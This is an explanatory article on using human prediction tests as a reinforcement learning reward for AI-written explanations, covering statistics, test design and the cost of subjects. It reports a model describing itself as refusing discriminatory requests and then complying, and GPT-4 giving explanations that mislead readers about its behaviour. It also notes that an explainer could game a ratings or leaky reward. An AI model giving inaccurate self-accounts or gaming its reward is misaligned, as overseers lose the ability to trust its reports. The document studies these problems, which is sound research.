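# Using human prediction tests as a reinforcement learning reward for explanations: cost, noise and sample size

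## What the test measures and what a training reward requires

An explanation of an AI model is a text, chart or list of influential words that should help a person understand why the model produces its outputs. One direct way to score an explanation is a prediction test. People read the explanation, then predict the model's outputs on new inputs, and the experimenter counts how often they are right. That count could also serve as the reward for training an AI system to write explanations through reinforcement learning, a family of training methods that make a system's better-scoring outputs more frequent. Each score takes time and money to collect and depends a good deal on chance, so the practical problem is how many human answers the training would need and what could replace some of them.

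In this example, the target model is a chatbot that declines some requests and complies with others. A second AI system, the explainer, writes a short description of when the target model declines. Human subjects read the description and then predict whether the target model will comply with each of a series of new requests, called items. Other subjects, the control arm, predict the same items without the description. The description's score is its gain, the difference in accuracy between the two groups. If subjects with the description are right 70% of the time and the control arm 60%, the gain is 10 percentage points.

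In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models in nearly this setting, with one model in both roles. They prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to describe how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. According to its description, it would not respond to them, so anyone who trusted the description would have predicted a refusal. But the model then complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers. After training, an auditor's refusal predictions from such descriptions rose from 36% to 92%. The auditor was a language model, so this result doesn't show how much a person would have gained.

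### Simulatability

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. An explanation improves simulatability to the extent that it raises the person's accuracy. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) say in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that this criterion concerns how useful the explanation is to the reader. Faithfulness, a different criterion, concerns how well the explanation reflects the model's own decision process.

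An explanation can be faithful without helping people predict the model, or the reverse. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model's raw weights, which are perfectly faithful but which no human reader can use. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, caution that an explanation may improve prediction and still be an after-the-fact story. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, argue that a wholly faithful and complete explanation would let its reader predict the model, so an explanation must have simulatability to be both faithful and complete. That seems right for an ideal reader, but the raw weights show that it can fail for a human one. Mills and colleagues also concede that simulatability does not measure whether an explanation leaves out what the reader does not need.

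Both forms of the test come from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, the subject gets an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, correct or not. In their version of counterfactual simulation, the subject sees an input and its output and says what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal instead had the experimenter edit the input and the subject predict the output on the edited version, because predictions are easier to collect at scale than creative answers. The later studies discussed here use "counterfactual simulation" in Hase and Bansal's sense.

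Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will infer that the model also answers "yes" for penguins, and the explanation is precise if it does. They found real cases where the inference failed. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco seldom eat pork for religious reasons. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

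*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the comparison in symbols. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's answer to it, *e* the explanation and *x′* the edited input. A predictor *P* first predicts the output on *x′* from (*x*, *y*, *x′*), and then predicts it again from (*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*). The explanation is the only thing that differs, so

gain = accuracy of *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*) − accuracy of *P*(*x*, *y*, *x′*).

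The form of the explanation affects how much human work the test requires. After reading a general description once, such as a rule about refusals, a subject can be tested on any number of items. An explanation of a single decision applies only to inputs close to that decision, so the subject must read a new explanation every few items. For their yes/no task, Chen and colleagues used language models to generate ten edited questions per explanation, because having people write them is expensive. Three people then judged each question, for a total of thirty judgments per explanation.

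### Why not reward something cheaper

Ratings are much cheaper to collect than predictions, and they would be the obvious reward if they tracked how much explanations improve predictions. Hase and Bansal tested this by having subjects rate explanations on a seven-point scale and then predict the model's output on an edited input. On movie reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. They note that this does not rule out a relationship. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between precision and plausibility. Precision is the share of edited inputs on which the reader's inference matches the model's output, and plausibility is how much people like an explanation for its factual correctness and coherence. The researchers concluded that training for human approval may not fix imprecise explanations.

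Confidence looks no better as a reward. In Hong and Roth's study, 28 volunteers predicted the yes/no answers of a "robot" (in fact GPT-4) to follow-up questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Text-similarity scores have a more basic defect because they measure only how closely an explanation's wording matches a reference text, and don't depend on what the model does with other inputs. The Casablanca explanation is coherent and factually sound, so it would probably score well against a reference written by a knowledgeable person, but it would still mislead a reader about GPT-4.

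*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the alternatives directly. Subjects judged whether a person or an AI system had written a Reddit-style post, using short hints about what to look for. One explainer was trained on a reward derived from recorded human decisions, and another on the preferences of an AI judge. In a later randomized experiment, subjects were right an estimated 63.7% of the time with hints from the first explainer and 51.0% with hints from the second, where guessing gives 50%. The AI judge was biased toward hints that implied a human author, preferring them in over 83% of cases even when the post was AI-written. This evidence is indirect here because the subjects predicted a fact about a text rather than a target model's output, and the preferences did not come from people. But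 it shows that rewarding usefulness and rewarding appeal can produce very different explainers.

### How reinforcement learning uses the score

A language model that writes explanations can produce different ones from the same prompt, some more probable than others. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. Shu and colleagues used a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each post, the explainer writes eight candidate explanations, and each gets a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). It then adjusts the explainer to make candidates above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

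Suppose a group has only four explanations, and their readers predict correctly 60%, 62%, 64% and 70% of the time. The average is 64% and the standard deviation is about 3.7 points. The adjusted scores are −1.1, −0.5, 0 and +1.6, so training reinforces the 70% explanation most strongly.

Subtracting a control accuracy of 60% from all four scores would not change these numbers, because the average would fall by the same amount. A control arm is needed to tell whether even the best explanation in a group helps, but not to rank the explanations, as long as they are all tested on the same items.

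Pres and colleagues score groups of explanations in a similar way. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, include the control in the reward. They train a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, by testing whether a second model can use it to predict the first model's answer on a changed input. As the control, the second model also predicts without seeing the reasoning. Reasoning counts as actively helpful if it turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and as actively harmful if it does the reverse. On closely related questions written by a language model, training improved the predictions by about 2 points.

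All three of these projects used a proxy reward, a cheap computed score in place of the measured human gain. None had people score explanations during training.

### The running case and four statistical terms

The worked examples that follow all assume that subjects correctly predict a target model's yes/no output 60% of the time without an explanation. Random guessing would give 50%. An explanation that raises subjects' accuracy to 65% has a gain of 5 points. The 60% baseline is realistic, since Hong and Roth's volunteers started at 61.4% and Hase and Bansal's students at about 63% on movie reviews.

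Measured accuracy varies by chance because any test collects a limited number of answers. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy that unlimited answers would give. In the running example, it is about 5 points with 100 independent answers and about 15 points with 10.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around the measured value, calculated so that if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. It extends roughly two standard errors to either side, so if 60 of 100 answers are correct, the interval is about 50% to 70%.

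The p-value of a gain is the probability of seeing a gain at least that large if the explanation had no effect. By convention, a gain is statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%.

Power is the probability that a test detects a true gain of a stated size. When power is low, failing to detect a gain is weak evidence that none exists.

For example, Hase and Bansal found that LIME, a method that lists the input features with the most influence on an output, raised accuracy on tables of personal data by 11.3 points, with an interval from about 2 to 20 and a p-value of 0.014. The gain is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain. A combination of several methods raised accuracy on movie reviews by 3.8 points, with an interval from about −7 to 15, so the true gain could be zero or more than 10 points.

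Hong and Roth's gain of 2 points is hard to interpret. If all answers were independent, 700 questions in each condition would give the difference a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is larger than the gain. They acknowledge that their study had limited power to detect small effects.

### Three uses of a human score

How much of this uncertainty is tolerable, and how many answers it takes to reduce it, depends on what the score is for.

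The test is usually used to compare two finished methods. All the answers subjects give with a method's explanations count towards that method's average, so the experimenter needs a precise score for each method but not for each explanation. Shu and colleagues compared four explainers using 7,455 answers from 693 participants, or roughly 1,900 answers per explainer. That was enough to distinguish the best explainer, which scored over 8 points higher than the others.

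Training rewards each explanation separately, so each needs its own score and answers can't be pooled across explanations. The training run of Shu and colleagues made three passes through 1,130 posts with eight explanations per post, or about 27,000 explanations in total. Ten human answers for each would have required about 271,000 answers, and each score would still have had a standard error of around 15 points. Their volunteers had supplied 21,263 decisions in four months. At that pace, the run would have taken more than four years. Fewer than ten answers might be enough, because errors in single scores partly cancel over thousands of updates, and a learning algorithm can use scores that are too noisy for a published comparison. But even one answer per explanation would have needed more human decisions than the project collected for training.

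Auditing a checkpoint, a saved version of the explainer partway through training, is much closer in cost to a comparison. The explainer trains on a proxy reward between audits, and each audit checks whether human gain still rises with the proxy reward. An audit again pools answers over many explanations, so one with a control arm might need a few thousand answers to match the precision that Shu and colleagues reached. The total cost grows with the number of audits, not the number of explanations the explainer writes.

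## Designing a test that isolates the effect of the explanation

A gain in human prediction scores is useful only if the explanation caused it. Subjects can also predict a model well because they know the true answer, because they have studied examples of the model's behaviour, or because the explanation states the output. Hase and Bansal say they ran the first prediction tests that guarded against all of these problems at once. They used a control, separate test inputs, balanced items and compulsory answers. Later experiments showed that the difficulty of the items also matters.

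Most of the experiments in this section date from 2018 to 2022, and their target models were small classifiers, which sort an input into one of two categories. The explanations were mostly highlighted words, highlighted image regions or lists of feature weights. We can't infer from these results how much a written explanation of a current language model would help, but the design problems haven't changed.

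### The control arm

People can learn to predict a model's outputs from examples alone. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), subjects studied images together with a model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new images. Subjects who never saw an explanation improved from 55.7% in the first session to 62.9% in the third on one task, and from 70.1% to 78.6% on another. If the experiment had only compared subjects who saw explanations with random guessing, all of this learning would have been credited to the explanations. The control group therefore needs to see the same examples and model outputs, without the explanation.

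*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. Highlights marked the part of each curve that determined the classification, and the researchers shifted the highlights sideways to make them less correct. Prediction accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct highlights and 54.4% when only 70% of the highlighted region was correct. The comparison between levels of correctness is sound, but the experiment had no control group without highlights, so the researchers could not tell whether the shifted highlights were merely useless or drew people away from something they would otherwise have noticed.

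An explanation might also raise accuracy just by making the task more engaging. To check this, Colin and colleagues gave a third group highlights that marked visually striking parts of the image and did not depend on the target model. Averaged over the three sessions, this group scored about 3 points below the subjects without highlights on one task, 4 points below on another and 2 points above on the third. Extra material alone evidently doesn't produce large gains. The equivalent for a written explanation would be a fluent paragraph of the same length with no information about the target model.

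Subjects may try less hard if they know they are in the control group, so it would be safer not to tell them. The instructions in *VisionLogic* (2025), which has a similar design, tell subjects who see no explanation that they are in the control group and ask them to do their best.

Experimenters also have to decide whether to test the same people with and without explanations. Hase and Bansal tested each subject first without explanations and then with them. Colin and colleagues object that these subjects saw the same items twice, always in that order, so practice may account for part of the gain. In their own study, they assigned different people to each condition.

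### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

In the original version of forward simulation, subjects see an explanation of the output they have to predict, and many explanations reveal that output. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability next to its list of influential features, so subjects can read the answer off the screen. Colin and colleagues point out that an explanation consisting only of the model's output would get a perfect score on such a test. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same inputs for explanation and for testing.

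Leakage complicates a comparison of finished methods, but it could make a training reward useless. Suppose the explainer knows that the chatbot declined a request, and subjects must predict the chatbot's response to that same request. The explainer would earn the maximum reward by writing "it declines", and reinforcement learning would make such texts more common.

Hase and Bansal prevented this in forward simulation by explaining one set of inputs and testing on another. In counterfactual simulation, the explanation can stay in view during the test because it concerns the original input, not the edited one. If the explanation is a general description of when a chatbot declines requests, the experimenter can choose the test requests after the explainer has finished writing it.

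Testing subjects on separate inputs demands more of their memory. Hase and Bansal's subjects studied 16 examples and could not look back at them while predicting, and some said they struggled to retain what they had learned. Colin and colleagues kept the five most recent training examples on the screen. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave subjects one test example after every two training examples.

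Baer and colleagues left the highlights visible during the test but placed them at random, independently of the correct answer. A highlight showed where to look, but the subject still had to work out whether the curve had a peak or a valley there. The researchers could do this because they had constructed the curves themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which uses an automated model in place of human subjects, also supplies explanations at test time, but only as lists of input features, on the grounds that natural-language explanations could leak the answer. A list of features can also leak the answer if it includes weights, because their sum may indicate the output.

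### Balancing the items

Hase and Bansal's target models were right about 81% of the time on movie reviews and 83% of the time on personal data. On a random sample of reviews, a subject who knew whether each review was positive could therefore predict the model's output about 81% of the time without knowing anything about the model. To remove this advantage, the researchers chose, for each of the model's two outputs, equal numbers of items it got right and wrong. A subject who always gives the true answer then scores 50%.

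In counterfactual simulation, subjects can take a different shortcut and assume that the edit doesn't change the output. To counter this, Hase and Bansal chose edits that changed the output half the time, and used a screening test to check that subjects understood this balance.

It can be hard to find enough of the model's mistakes. For a task based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Colin and colleagues had to look for two categories that the model often confused, and settled on red foxes and kit foxes. Other researchers chose tasks in which prior knowledge helps little. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, asked subjects to recommend meals for an alien. Arora and colleagues used a classifier that distinguishes genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do correctly only about 60% of the time.

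Language models that take the test in a person's place can make the same error. Hase and Potts warn theirs in the prompt that assuming the target model answers correctly won't work. Such a warning may help, but balanced items keep the strategy from working even if the predictor ignores the warning.

Requests to a chatbot have no true label for whether it should decline them, but subjects still have expectations about which ones it ought to decline. An experimenter could ask a separate group of people what they expect, then choose requests so that the chatbot does the opposite on half of them.

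Balancing changes what the gain measures. Suppose that control subjects in the running case are right on 80% of the items where the target model is right and on 40% of those where it is wrong. Their accuracy on balanced items is then 60%. If an explanation that reveals one kind of mistake raises the 40% to 50%, accuracy on balanced items rises to 65%, a gain of 5 points. If the model is right 80% of the time in ordinary use, the same explanation raises accuracy in ordinary use from 72% to 74%, a gain of 2 points. Experimenters can calculate both gains from the same answers if they record accuracy separately for items the model gets right and items it gets wrong.

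### Forced answers and item difficulty

If subjects may skip items and the experimenter scores only the items they answer, an explanation that helps with few items can score very well. For example, an explanation might raise accuracy from a 60% baseline to 95% on 10% of the items and not help with the rest. Subjects who answer only those items score 95%, but subjects who must answer every item score 63.5%, a gain of 3.5 points. Hase and Bansal required an answer on every item for this reason.

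One of their examples shows how narrow an explanation can be. The target model had classified a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive. Anchor, a method that looks for conditions under which the output almost always stays the same, gave only the presence of the word "bittersweet" as its explanation. The edited review began "A teary film", so the condition no longer applied and the explanation gave the subject no basis for predicting the model's output.

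Items that are too easy or too hard limit the gain an explanation can produce. If 95% of control subjects get an item right, the gain can be at most 5 percentage points. Hong and Roth saw this with language models as judges. The stronger judge did so well on one type of question without explanations that adding them could help little.

An item can also be too hard for even a good explanation to help. With fully correct highlights, 23 of Baer and colleagues' 51 subjects predicted at least 80% of the test items correctly, but many of the others stayed close to chance. The highlights marked where the relevant feature was, but subjects had to work out the rule themselves. A small pilot can catch both problems if it includes a control arm and a reference explanation that the experimenter knows to be accurate and clear. Items that nearly everyone predicts without help, or that subjects can't predict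 even with the reference explanation, add to the cost of the test but provide very little information. The experimenter should remove them before the main test, since removing items after seeing its results could bias the gain.

### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. They excluded two for low screening scores and one for finishing implausibly fast. Ten took a second test with a different method and dataset, which brought the total to 39 user tests and 2,166 responses.

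One dataset contained excerpts from movie reviews, which the target model classified as positive or negative. The other contained tables of personal data, from which the target model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The target model for the tables was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units each, which is tiny by current standards.

The five explanation methods were LIME, Anchor, Prototype, Decision Boundary and Composite. Prototype compares the input with a similar known case. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that would reverse the output. Composite combines the other four.

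In the forward test, subjects first studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's outputs. They then predicted the outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs in the Pre phase. Next they reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again in the Post phase. In the counterfactual test, the Pre phase showed each original input with its true label and the model's output, and the Post phase repeated the same items with an explanation of that output.

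The gain is Post accuracy minus Pre accuracy. The table gives it in percentage points, with the half-width of the 95% confidence interval after the ± sign. The first two columns of results group the answers by dataset, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

| Method | Movie reviews | Personal data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | **+11.25 ± 8.83** | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
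| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **+9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two gains in bold are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The other 18 intervals include zero, but most also include gains of 10 points or more, so we can't conclude from this experiment that those methods don't work.

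The two significant gains could also be false positives. If no explanation had any effect, each of the twenty estimates would still have a 5% chance of being significant, so we would expect about one false positive. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of estimates, giving 0.25% here. The p-values are 1.4% for LIME and 3.2% for Prototype, so neither gain is significant after the correction.

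The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here because the two halves of the table reuse the same answers. But even if we count only the five methods within a single column, the threshold is 1% and neither result meets it. Hase and Bansal call the improvement from LIME on personal data "definitive", but they also advise caution because the intervals are wide. I think the caution is better justified, and that both results are tentative until a larger experiment confirms them.

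The intervals are wide partly because few people took part. The 39 user tests covered ten combinations of method and dataset, or about four tests per combination. All subjects within a dataset also saw the same items, which made the comparison between methods fairer but, as the researchers note, reduced the information from each additional test.

### Ratings against measured gains

The methods that Hase and Bansal's subjects rated highest were not always the most helpful. Composite had the second-highest average rating on both datasets, but its measured gain on personal data was only 0.33 points. LIME had the highest rating on movie reviews, where its gain was about 1 point.

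The researchers also compared ratings with accuracy on individual answers. On personal data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points, nearly the same range as on movie reviews. They then adjusted the movie-review ratings for each subject's habit of rating high or low. A rating one standard deviation above the subject's own average was associated with a change of between −3.9 and +12.2 points, so even the direction of the relationship is uncertain.

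Later experiments give more reason to doubt ratings. Baer and colleagues' subjects rated the highlights on five statements, and on average none of these ratings correlated with accuracy above 0.24. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) When the highlights were fully correct, the correlations rose to between 0.28 and 0.43, but at lower levels of correctness most were close to zero. So the ratings were least informative about the worst explanations, which are the most important ones to identify in training.

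Ratings may also depend on properties that don't affect how well people predict. Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rules that described their alien's preferences. Subjects rated longer rules as harder to use, but the number of lines had no detectable effect on accuracy. An explainer trained on those ratings would learn to write shorter explanations whether or not they improved predictions.

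Two experiments compared useful explanations with placebo explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations significantly improved subjects' performance, but survey ratings did not differ significantly between useful explanations, placebos and no explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), subjects reported satisfaction with placebos, and satisfaction correlated only weakly with test scores. These experiments measured task performance rather than prediction of a model, so they are only indirect evidence about prediction tests.

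Average ratings over many people may still contain some information about how well they can predict the AI. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59% of subjects with fully correct highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% and 37% in the two least correct conditions. Accuracy fell in the same order. But 37% of subjects claimed to understand the AI in a condition where average accuracy was 52.5%, barely above guessing. If ratings were the reward, an explainer could do quite well by making people feel that they understood. Ratings could replace prediction tests only if researchers first showed that higher ratings go with larger gains in prediction accuracy for that explainer, and kept checking this as training changed the explanations.

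### How large the gains are

Hase and Bansal's gains may have been small because their subjects had too little contact with the target model. Arora and colleagues tested this by letting subjects experiment with the model. They recruited 173 crowdworkers to predict whether a classifier would label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. After each prediction, subjects edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its output, and saw the effect within seconds. They made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each subject saw the model's output on about 225 texts. During training, subjects in the explanation groups also saw highlighted words, and the highlighting changed as they edited.

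None of the five kinds of explanation significantly improved prediction. The estimated gains ranged from −1.7 to +3.4 points, and no confidence interval extended above 8.8 points. Control subjects were right only 53.1% of the time for one classifier and 57.1% for the other, so the task may have been too hard for an explanation to help.

The editing results suggest that some subjects had learned something the prediction test didn't measure. One group saw a list of the words most strongly associated with each output of BERT, an early Google language model used as one of the classifiers. When they later edited new reviews without the list, they reversed BERT's output 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the control arm. But they predicted BERT's outputs correctly only 55.7% of the time, slightly less often than the control arm. Subjects who know a few influential words can push the output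 in one direction, but to predict it they have to weigh all the words in the review against each other. Arora and colleagues recommend editing tests for this reason, and a reward based on prediction alone would have given the list no credit.

Colin and colleagues found much larger gains on some tasks. They recruited 1,150 people and tested six methods that highlight influential parts of an image. Each condition had about 30 subjects, who each studied 15 training images and then made 21 predictions, giving roughly 630 answers per condition. Hase and Bansal's result for LIME on personal data was based on 179 answers.

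In the first task, the target model was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Subjects who saw highlights from Grad-CAM, the best method for this task, averaged 82.5% accuracy over the three sessions, and those without explanations averaged 61.6%. The gain of about 21 points was significant (p < 0.001) after a correction for comparing several methods. The second task used leaves from two plant families that laypeople find hard to tell apart. The best methods raised accuracy by almost 10 points, and three of the six were significantly better than no explanation. In the third task, with the red and kit foxes, no method improved prediction.

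The size of the gain seems to depend on what subjects have to discover. Once highlights show that a model relies on the snow, the rule is easy to state and apply. With the foxes, highlights around the ears don't show which ear shape the model associates with which fox. Colin and colleagues found that highlights helped less when the two categories' highlighted regions looked more alike. A written explanation could in principle describe the shape of the ear, so this limit may not apply to a language model that writes explanations. But Hong and Roth's written explanations of GPT-4 gained only 2 points with human subjects.

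The average gains in these experiments range from slightly below zero to about 21 points. The largest came from a model with one simple and surprising flaw. Half of Hase and Bansal's twenty estimates are below about 3 points, and all of Arora and colleagues' are below 4. On the leaves, the two best methods differed by only about 0.2 points. During training, the reward has to rank several explanations that one explainer wrote from the same prompt, and these will probably differ less than methods as unlike as LIME and Prototype. In the running case, where accuracy starts at 60%, the reward has to distinguish an explanation that raises it to 63% from one that raises it to 62%.

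## Choosing and paying subjects: crowdworkers, students and experts

It takes many answers to distinguish explanations whose gains differ by only a point or two, so the price per answer largely determines how much of the training can rely on people. The choice of subjects also affects what the explainer learns, because an explanation that helps one reader may not help another.

### The cost of one usable answer

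An experimenter pays for the subjects' time, for the platform that finds them, and for answers that later turn out to be unusable. The cost of each answer that remains is

cost per usable answer = ((*s* + *T*/*m*) / 3600) × *w* × (1 + *f*) / *k* + *F*/*N*.

Here *s* is the number of seconds a subject spends on an item, *w* is the hourly pay, *f* is the platform's fee as a fraction of that pay, and *k* is the share of answers the experimenter keeps. Each subject also spends *T* seconds on instructions, practice and reading the explanation before answering *m* items, which adds *T*/*m* seconds per item. The last term divides fixed costs *F*, such as software and pilot tests, by the number of usable answers *N*.

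*What is your pricing?* gives current figures for Prolific, one of the main panels researchers use to recruit people online. Prolific requires researchers to pay subjects at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. Its fee is 42.857% of subjects' pay for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits. It doesn't charge for people who abandon a study or run out of time. Prolific checks the hourly rate against the median time subjects took, so underestimating the length of a test doesn't make it cheaper.

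Suppose a crowdworker spends 10 minutes preparing and then answers 40 items at 30 seconds each. The session lasts half an hour and pays $6 at the recommended rate. With the company fee it costs $8.57, or 21 cents per answer. If the experimenter keeps 90% of the answers, each usable one costs 24 cents.

Long sessions are cheaper per answer because they spread the preparation over more answers. If the same crowdworker answered only 10 items after the 10 minutes of preparation, each usable answer would cost 48 cents. General descriptions are therefore cheaper to test than explanations of single decisions.

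I assume a rate of $100 an hour for machine learning experts. This is a guess; Prolific says only that some audiences usually need a higher reward. An experimenter who hires experts directly pays no platform fee, so the same half-hour session costs $50. If 95% of the answers are kept, each usable answer costs $1.32.

Students fall between crowdworkers and experts in cost. If a student earns $15 an hour and an assistant earning $30 an hour supervises five students at a time, each half-hour session costs $10.50 per student. Hase and Bansal kept data from 29 of their 32 undergraduates, and at that retention rate a usable answer costs 29 cents.

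| Subjects | Hourly pay | Other cost per session | Share kept | Cost per usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, few exclusions | $12 | $2.57 fee | 90% | $0.24 |
| Crowdworkers, many exclusions | $12 | $2.57 fee | 54% | $0.40 |
| Supervised students | $15 | $3.00 supervision | 91% | $0.29 |
| Machine learning experts | $100 | none | 95% | $1.32 |

These figures exclude fixed costs, which can easily be larger. If the software and pilot cost $5,000, they add 50 cents to each of 10,000 answers but only 5 cents to each of 100,000.

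In the running example, 100 answers gave a standard error of about 5 points. At these prices, scoring one explanation to that precision costs $24 with crowdworkers and $132 with experts.

### How many answers survive

The 54% in the table comes from *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025), a study of how people respond to AI-written explanations of film recommendations. Feng et al. recruited subjects through Cint, a survey platform, at about $15 an hour. They kept 759 of the 1,401 people who completed the survey, removing those who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering at random, or rated the explanations in less than about six seconds. They still paid the people they removed.

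Feng and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 750 subjects, so an experimenter who budgeted for 750 completed surveys would have had roughly 400 usable ones. Dividing by the share kept somewhat overstates the loss, because anyone who failed the first attention check skipped to the end of the survey. Early checks save money when the platform lets the experimenter pay less to people who fail them. On Prolific, for example, people who fail a study's own screening questions receive a small payment for the time they spent on them.

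The researchers registered their exclusion rules before the main experiment. This is especially important for a prediction test, where researchers might otherwise drop subjects who score near 50% because they assume those subjects weren't trying. Some of them may have tried hard with a bad explanation, and dropping them would make the explanation look better than it is.

### What each group can be asked

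Crowdworkers are a natural choice for testing a description of when a chatbot declines requests, because understanding it takes no technical background. Lay subjects have also done well on some explanations of a model's internal components, even though these seem to require more expertise.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of feature maps, which are parts of an image-recognition network that respond to particular visual patterns. Subjects saw example images that strongly activated a feature map, then chose which of two new images would also activate it. In one experiment, 10 subjects were right 92% of the time with natural example images and 82% with computer-generated ones. Without examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

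A second experiment, with 23 people, compared laypeople with subjects who knew this type of network. Borowski and colleagues expected a difference but found no significant one (p = 0.44). With so few people, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for experts. The items were also easy by design, because the researchers picked test images with extremely high and extremely low activations.

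Later experiments used the same approach with larger groups of laypeople. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) reports more than 12,000 trials with 323 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, and two of the researchers. Subjects compared two versions of a photograph with different regions covered and chose the one that better matched a set of reference images. The instructions did not ask about the activation of a network unit. For *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), 191 subjects from Prolific did a similar task, some in a control group that saw no reference images.

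Experimenters can test crowdworkers on a model's internals if they can turn the question into a choice between things the workers can see or read. A layperson could probably use the explanation "this unit responds to legal disclaimers" to pick which of two sentences activates the unit more. An explanation in terms of attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information between words, would mean little to someone with ten minutes of preparation.

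Students who have taken a relevant course, like the subjects in Hase and Bansal's study, can handle more technical material, and an experimenter can keep them for longer and watch them work. But a university has a limited number of them. Volunteers cost even less, and Shu and colleagues relied on them for their training data, but the experimenter can't control how fast their answers arrive.

### Experts and novices with the same explanation

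Subjects' knowledge can change which explanation helps them most. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) found this in Quizbowl, a trivia game where a question appears word by word and players try to answer before it ends. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five. Each player had a computer teammate that updated its guesses every four words, and the player had to decide when a guess was good enough to use.

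The researchers gave players up to three aids. One listed the computer's top ten guesses with their scores, another highlighted important words in the question, and the third showed passages from the training data that supported the top guess. They switched each aid on or off at random for every question, so players served as their own controls. The analysis covered 1,983 answers from 30 Quizbowl enthusiasts and 600 answers from 30 MTurk workers, and adjusted for the player, the question and how early the player answered.

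Highlighted words were the most helpful single aid for the enthusiasts, while supporting passages were the most helpful for the MTurk workers. Showing both helped the enthusiasts even more but gave the MTurk workers no extra benefit, possibly because they had too much to read in the time available.

The MTurk workers also trusted the computer too readily. They answered much later in the question than the enthusiasts when they had no aids, but at about the same point when they had them, even though they were less accurate. The enthusiasts were better at ignoring bad suggestions, but their confidence sometimes led them to wrong answers. Three of them rejected the computer's correct guess of Copernicus and gave other answers after seeing a supporting passage with a confusing "not".

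This result is limited evidence about prediction tests. The enthusiasts were experts in trivia, not in AI. They also competed against each other while the MTurk workers played alone, so the setting may explain some of the difference. Players were scored on answering the question, not on predicting the computer's output, but deciding whether to accept the computer's guess involves predicting whether it is right, which is a closely related skill.

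Other studies suggest that AI experts usually get more from explanations than novices do. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study in which Zöller and colleagues tested explanations of a system that builds machine learning models automatically. Among their 36 participants, only machine learning experts gained a better understanding of the learning process. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, also concludes that experts usually gain more, and adds that novices are more likely to feel satisfied with an explanation that hasn't helped them.

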